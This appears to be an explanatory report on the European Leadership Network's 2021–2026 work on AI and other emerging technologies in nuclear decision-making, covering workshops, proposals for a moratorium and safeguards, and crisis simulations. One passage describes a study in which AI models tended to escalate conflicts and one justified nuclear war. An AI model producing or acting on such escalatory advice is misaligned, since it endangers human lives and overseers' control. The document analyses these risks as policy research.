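### The workshop with the German foreign ministry

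After the January exercise, the ELN and the German Federal Foreign Office held a much larger meeting on 22 and 23 March 2021, with 78 experts and officials on the first day and 69 on the second. Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey (2021) summarised the discussions in *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control*, published that June.

Participants said that hypersonic missiles do not necessarily reach their targets sooner than existing intercontinental missiles, contrary to a common belief. They said the greater problem is uncertainty, above all about whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. A government that assumes the worst may feel it has to use its own weapons before it loses them.

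One panel looked for lessons in business. Financial executives, like nuclear commanders, take important decisions with too much information, and biotechnology firms have to protect automated production lines from sabotage, as states must protect their command systems. The comparison is limited because nuclear commanders have far fewer failures to learn from than companies, which have frequent small ones.

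Another panel discussed how technology could help arms control. Image-search software can already help analysts recognise missile transports in photographs, and shared digital ledgers could make records of nuclear material harder to falsify. Participants said that analysts, who once struggled to find relevant information, now had so much of it that they needed machines to sort it.

The workshop's participants agreed unanimously that losing human control over nuclear decisions could be disastrous. Several doubted, however, that people would be able to keep up with the flow of information, and some wanted the nuclear powers to agree to keep AI out of these decisions. The first recommendation was that the United States hold regular talks with Russia and with China. The most specific was that states agree not to launch massive cyberattacks on each other's nuclear and conventional command systems.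 Other recommendations, such as better-informed politicians and more imaginative solutions, gave governments little to act on.

### Methods, arms control and the final recommendations

The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, was to develop methods to help decision-makers cope with many technologies at once. It does not appear to have published a report on this work. Chatham House (2022), a London think tank, independently studied some of the same questions, using complexity studies and historical cases to examine how human and machine errors, personal beliefs and culture can affect nuclear decisions.

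The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, led the last strand and held five online workshops, each with 12 to 20 participants. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, identified four dangers: a faster pace of conflict, greater uncertainty, a smaller role for people and an arms race. She also recorded the scepticism of General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, who saw no "game-changing effects" from the small number of Kinzhal hypersonic missiles Russia had fired in Ukraine in 2022.

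Four of the five workshops dealt with one technology each, and the fifth combined drones with autonomous weapons. The ELN had criticised earlier research for studying technologies separately, but its own arms control strand largely did the same. There was a practical reason for this, since negotiators have to define what they are limiting, and it is hard to write a treaty about how technologies interact. Bugos tried to reconnect the technologies by proposing many smaller measures across them that would work together.

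The ELN seems to have published no single closing report. The project's main recommendations are in the studies by Bugos and by Durkalec and colleagues, which differ mainly in where they would begin. Durkalec and the other Livermore researchers wanted each government to start with its own forces by testing how well systems that depend on new technologies would survive in a conflict, including those systems in nuclear exercises and looking for unintended effects. The findings could then be a basis for talks with other governments. Bugos put more weight on agreement between states. She thought that within five years governments could set up crisis communications, agree on definitions and norms, and make unilateral promises, but that more formal arms control would take up to ten years or longer.

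States struggled to agree even on general language. The draft final document of the 2022 NPT review mentioned the need to understand and reduce vulnerabilities related to emerging technologies but, as King's College London's *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* notes, did not explain how. Russia blocked the document's adoption. The ELN's next project kept the idea of combined effects and produced a framework that a nuclear power could apply without waiting for the others. Bianco and Paul (2024) set out this framework in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*.

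## Artificial intelligence in nuclear decisions, 2023 to 2026

The 2020 project treated AI as one technology among several. In 2023 the ELN also began to study it separately, in connection with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Bianco and Paul note that such a system may involve hundreds or thousands of people, and that Britain's must be able to get an authenticated firing message to its submarines in all foreseeable circumstances.

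### Where AI could enter

In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) described the parts of NC3 that might use AI. Early-warning systems use satellites, radar and other sensors to detect a launch, alert commanders and work out what kind of attack is coming. AI could sort the sensor data faster. In intelligence work, it could search satellite photographs for signs that an enemy is preparing to fire. Decision-support software could suggest responses or targets to leaders. In the communications network, AI could find working routes for messages and spot intruders.

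Some automation in these systems dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union used computers that followed fixed rules to plan launch orders, guide missiles and process radar data. Both countries found that automated warning produced false alarms, and they kept officers to check it. A program with fixed rules handles events its programmers did not foresee badly, but an engineer can usually trace its mistakes. Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, produces models by finding patterns in huge amounts of data, and even the developers cannot fully explain how these models reach an answer.

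### What the five nuclear powers wanted

Alice Saltini, then the ELN's research coordinator, presented her study on 13 November 2023. The Arms Control Association's *The Risks That AI Poses for Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023) lists among the speakers an official from the US State Department, which had paid for the study.

Governments had published little about AI in their nuclear forces, and most of the existing research concerned the United States. The ELN therefore commissioned bibliographies on China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom from experts outside government, and Saltini used public documents to research the United States. The writers presented their findings at one workshop. At a second, analysts, defence practitioners and company representatives from all five states worked on recommendations.

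The study covers five countries, but *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's account of a March 2024 panel, mentions four. It omits the United States, probably because the speakers presented the four countries in the bibliographies.

| State | Interest in AI | Human control and reservations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Faster warning, more time for leaders, quicker orders, better targeting | Clear official support for a human in the loop; concern about accidental launches |
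| United Kingdom | Data analysis and decision support | Commitment to human political control; almost no official discussion of AI in nuclear forces |
| France | Data analysis, logistics and training, with little said about nuclear uses | Central role for people; concern that other states will rely on AI too much |
| China | Warning, intelligence, decision support, targeting | Official support for human control of weapons, without specific mention of nuclear ones |
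| Russia | Radar processing, routine decision support, guarding sites | Agreement among experts that people should stay central; less official detail than in China |

Saltini inferred from these sources that none of the five wanted to automate the whole decision. But they had no shared definition of "human in the loop". The phrase could describe an officer who examines the raw data or one who only approves a recommendation on a screen. The evidence was also uneven, because much of the material on China and Russia came from analysts, whose hopes for AI may differ from their governments' plans.

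She tried to connect each state's interest in AI to its nuclear doctrine. A country that promises never to use nuclear weapons first, as China does, would want AI for early warning so it could survive an attack and retaliate. But she expected countries that might strike first to want better early warning too, so doctrine explains less than her argument suggests.

The second workshop also included two tabletop exercises, in which players believed that an adversary had added AI to its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. Many players went back to traditional systems when they had too much information. Players tended to trust AI advice that agreed with what they already thought, and younger players seemed more willing to trust it in general. Saltini presented these as observations, without figures. Participants also wanted separate warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data,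 so that the same error would not appear in all of them and be mistaken for confirmation.

### The proposed moratorium

Saltini suggested that the five states rate each possible use of AI in two ways. The first rating covers how well people understand the model, how widely it can be applied, how often it produces false answers that sound confident, and how easily hackers could alter it. The second covers the impact of the job and how much of it the system does without supervision. The impact is low for planning message routes, moderate for analysing sensor data, high for suggesting a response in a crisis, and very high for automatic retaliation.

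She offered this as a first version, without numerical scores. Some jobs fit more than one level. A program that reads satellite photographs counts as sensor-data analysis, but it belongs in the high-impact group if it is used to look for launch preparations. States could easily disagree about how to classify it.

Saltini's main proposal was a moratorium on putting the riskiest models, including large language models, into the most sensitive parts of NC3. In the full study, it would last until the models were "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks were solved. That might never happen, so the moratorium could amount to a permanent ban. The summary on the ELN website sets an easier condition, agreement on a comprehensive risk framework, under which the moratorium could end as soon as five governments agreed on a document.

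At the Vienna panel, some participants objected that mapping risks gives only a snapshot of a technology that keeps changing. Saltini replied that her measures could also be applied to future systems. Oleg Shakirov, who spoke about Russia, doubted that anyone could separate the technology from the politics between the states using it. According to VCDNP, Fei Su of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said that governments had no benchmarks for how much AI was acceptable or what other countries might see as escalation.

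The ELN's founding sponsor, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025), later emphasised the benefits more. It found that AI and other commercial technologies could create new vulnerabilities and routes to escalation, but could also make warning more reliable. It recommended that the United States innovate when it modernises its nuclear forces instead of simply replacing Cold War systems. A strict moratorium could delay some of that innovation.

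Saltini wrote in 2023 that efforts to make deep learning understandable had produced few results. Models have become far more capable since, so her judgements about particular kinds of model are dated, although she designed the rating method to work for later kinds too.

### The 2025 policy brief

Saltini had left the ELN by the time it published her next paper on the subject, originally written for a seminar of the EU's network of non-proliferation think tanks. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) thought AI most useful for narrow tasks with human oversight and a backup. It could help analysts to recognise launch preparations or distinguish between types of attack. Even its fabrications might be useful in war games, where unexpected scenarios can help officers to prepare.

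Saltini weighed this against four weaknesses: unreliability, opacity, exposure to cyberattack, and misalignment, meaning that a system may pursue aims its users did not intend. She illustrated misalignment with a simulation in which five AI models tended to escalate conflicts and one model's output justified nuclear war as a way to peace. The researchers had tested the models without special preparation, and she noted that further training would probably change their default behaviour.

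She also pointed to dangers outside the nuclear system. If a conventional intelligence platform used faulty AI, its errors could reach nuclear commanders even if NC3 itself contained no such software. AI that works well can also create risks. If a state suddenly becomes able to detect enemy movements much faster, its rivals may build countermeasures or change their own nuclear plans.

In the brief, Saltini wanted governments to set thresholds, on the principle that no failure of AI should be able to cause a catastrophe. She did not call for a moratorium. She asked the EU to fund research on where the thresholds should lie, to set up a task force on AI and nuclear weapons before the next international summit on military AI, and to submit a working paper to the 2026 NPT review conference.

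The EU could do all this without anyone's permission, but it has no nuclear weapons and only one nuclear-armed member, France. Saltini also acknowledged that even if all the nuclear powers promised that people would have the final say, there would be no simple way to check. The same problem would affect a moratorium or a threshold that depended on inspecting another country's secret software.

### The Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework

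The framework that Bianco and Paul published in July 2024 partly avoids this problem, because a government can use it alone. The ELN had worked out the framework's main elements at a workshop in the German foreign ministry that April. It covers AI, autonomous weapons and drones, anti-satellite weapons, cyber operations, deepfakes and quantum technology. Bianco and Paul left out hypersonic missiles, partly because some ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speeds.

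Bianco and Paul divided the risks into three levels: those from the technology itself, such as a malfunction, those from its users, who may rely on it too much, and those from relations between states. For each risk they gave "guardrails", or recommended actions and public pledges, and open questions for a government to ask itself. They intended the guardrails for talks with the United States, Britain and France, and the questions mainly for countries less willing to adopt the guardrails. States without nuclear weapons could use the same questions to press the nuclear powers about their practices.

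Suppose that a country wants to add an AI model to its early-warning centre. The model might report an attack that is not happening, and do so with high confidence. Under "malfunction", the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024) sets out five measures:

- The government assesses the model regularly, as part of its defence reviews, and states how it measures reliability, accuracy and security.
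- It uses the model only for tasks on which it has thoroughly tested it, and decides what counts as passing.
- It conducts a fail-safe review, an examination of how its nuclear forces could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. It repeats the review as technology and threats change.
- It keeps people in control and maintains parallel systems, manual procedures and other channels for urgent alerts in case the model fails.
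- It promises publicly not to put such systems into NC3 unless they are "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy".

The fourth measure is probably the most useful for the warning centre. If a separate radar system showed no missiles, officers would have a reason to doubt the model. But the backup would have to use different data and software, or it could make the same mistake as the model.

The framework sets no standard that the answers must meet, so a ministry could answer every question in secret, decide that its own software was trustworthy and go ahead. Most of the measures deal with one system or one type of failure at a time, although the framework was meant to address the combined effects of several technologies. A government would still have to work out how, for example, a cyberattack and a deepfake might together make an AI error harder to notice.

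The United States was already conducting a fail-safe review when the ELN recommended such reviews in its framework. In 2024 the ELN held two meetings on the subject, in London and Paris, with officials and outside experts. In April 2025, Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) wrote that the other four nuclear powers recognised by the NPT had not yet followed the American example.

### Testing the framework with AI

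On 29 and 30 October 2024 the ELN tested two AI-driven prototypes that simulated nuclear crises. Adarga, a defence software company, built one, and the AI and Cyber Futures Institute at Charles Sturt University in Australia built the other. Both were meant to show how new technologies affected decisions and whether the framework reduced the danger.

According to the *ELN workshop report* (2024), the experts praised the tools' potential and supported the framework's measures. The report does not compare crises played with and without the framework, so it offers little evidence that the tools or the measures worked. The ELN was also reporting on a test of its own framework.

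The Australian institute's prototype was an early version of a "digital twin", an engineering term for a virtual copy of a machine or system that receives new data from the original, for example from sensors in an aircraft engine. Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, who included members of the institute, thought that a twin of nuclear decision-making could help leaders find weaknesses in NC3 and replay old crises with one factor changed. In one example, they attribute the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to radar, but the warning came from satellites.

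They argued that ordinary risk analysis works poorly for nuclear crises because there have been so few. The same shortage makes it hard to build a realistic digital twin, and nothing equivalent to the engine's sensors can show what a president will do. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* objects more broadly that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. On this view, exercises are still worth holding, but they cannot prove that a system is safe.

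Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues warned that nuclear states could misuse digital twins to plan how to fight a nuclear war, which would make their rivals more suspicious. They wanted the five powers to discuss the technology openly and exchange some of the data.

### How people and machines reinforce each other's errors

The ELN used the digital twin again for a workshop on bias with members of its younger network. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) lists seven biases that participants thought especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis. These biases include overconfidence, the illusion of control, worst-case thinking, and the belief that one's own weapons are defensive while the enemy's similar weapons are aggressive.

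AI could make these biases stronger or weaker. Participants tended to accept its output when it supported their views and dismiss it when it did not, much as players had in Saltini's exercises. If a general already expects an attack and the software rates one as likely, the general becomes more certain and speaks with more confidence, and junior officers keep their doubts to themselves. The group then seems to have two independent reasons to believe in the attack, although the general's expectation may have determined how much weight the software received. The same software could help if it drew attention to an unquestioned assumption.

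Each group played the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technologies. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI-based warnings, taken from the framework, at points where bias might affect a decision. The warnings did not recommend what to do.

This design makes it hard to tell whether the warnings helped. By the third round the players had faced the crisis twice, so they might have done better even without the warnings. A fairer test would give some groups the warnings and let others play a third round without them. People may also treat a warning about bias as they treat other AI output, and ignore it when it challenges them.

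The ELN has since applied the idea to Russia. Its paper *Getting deterrence right* describes a project on the biases most likely to affect Russian nuclear decisions, with simulations that strengthen or remove a bias to see how the outcome changes. The project relies on expert interviews, which will be harder to arrange inside Russia now that Russian authorities have declared the ELN undesirable.

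### Firebreaks

Firebreaks is a joint project of the ELN, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, with money from the Carnegie Corporation. It aims to list specific measures that would stop an AI failure from spreading through nuclear operations.

The partners regard keeping a "human in the loop" as necessary but insufficient. In 2024 the US Congress endorsed the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That rule would prevent a computer from launching missiles alone, but a president could still act on a false warning that nobody had time to check, which is the weakness seen in the ELN's 2021 scenario.

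AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reaches a similar conclusion from a more sceptical starting point. It argues that no government is likely to let machines decide on a launch, so policy should focus on how arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines could make people more likely to start a war. If this is right, a treaty that banned only automated launch would forbid something governments did not plan to do.

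The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes two phases of work. The partners first draw up the measures and test them for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises. They then ask experts on other nuclear powers whether the measures would work in those countries. An American measure may not transfer easily, since countries differ in who can authorise a launch and how orders reach their forces. The ELN works mainly on this second phase, where it can use its European contacts.

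The project page lists no publications. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* gives some idea of what a firebreak might be, though it does not present its proposals as results of the project. It suggests automatic barriers in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, independent audits, and regular reports by military officials. The audits would go further than the ELN's framework, under which a government assesses itself.

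### Influence on governments

The European Leadership Network (ELN) reports that in 2024 it presented the framework and prototypes to British parliamentarians and at international meetings, including the preparatory meeting for the 2026 NPT review conference. These presentations show that the ELN reached the people it wanted to influence. The ELN also credits its meetings on fail-safe reviews with building trust between nuclear powers, but this is its own assessment, and it names no decision that a government changed as a result.

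Official interest in the subject is easier to establish. The American and German governments paid for much of the research, and Saltini records that Germany held two events of its own on new technologies and nuclear decisions at the 2024 preparatory meeting. Both governments were probably interested in the findings, but their funding does not show that they adopted them.

More governments promised human control over nuclear decisions during these years, but the promise predates the ELN's AI studies. The United States, Britain and France made it in a paper for the NPT review conference in July 2022, sixteen months before Saltini presented her work. The text from a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024 repeated much of the wording. China did not sign it, but two months later its leader, Xi Jinping, and President Joe Biden jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear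 weapons.

The NPT's members had made less progress. Saltini wrote in February 2025 that they had not significantly discussed AI and nuclear weapons. In January 2026 the European Leadership Network published a commentary by Bailey Schiff and Diya Ashtakala urging NPT members to take up emerging technologies at that year's review conference. Schiff and Ashtakala thought the subject might offer a way around the treaty's older disputes.

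Outside the ELN, Browne is an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the development of the most powerful AI systems. RUSI's *Lord Des Browne* lists this position but does not describe what he does there. ControlAI deals with advanced AI in general, whereas the ELN mainly studies AI's effects on security and nuclear weapons. Neither Browne's advice to ControlAI nor Saltini's proposed moratorium is ELN policy.
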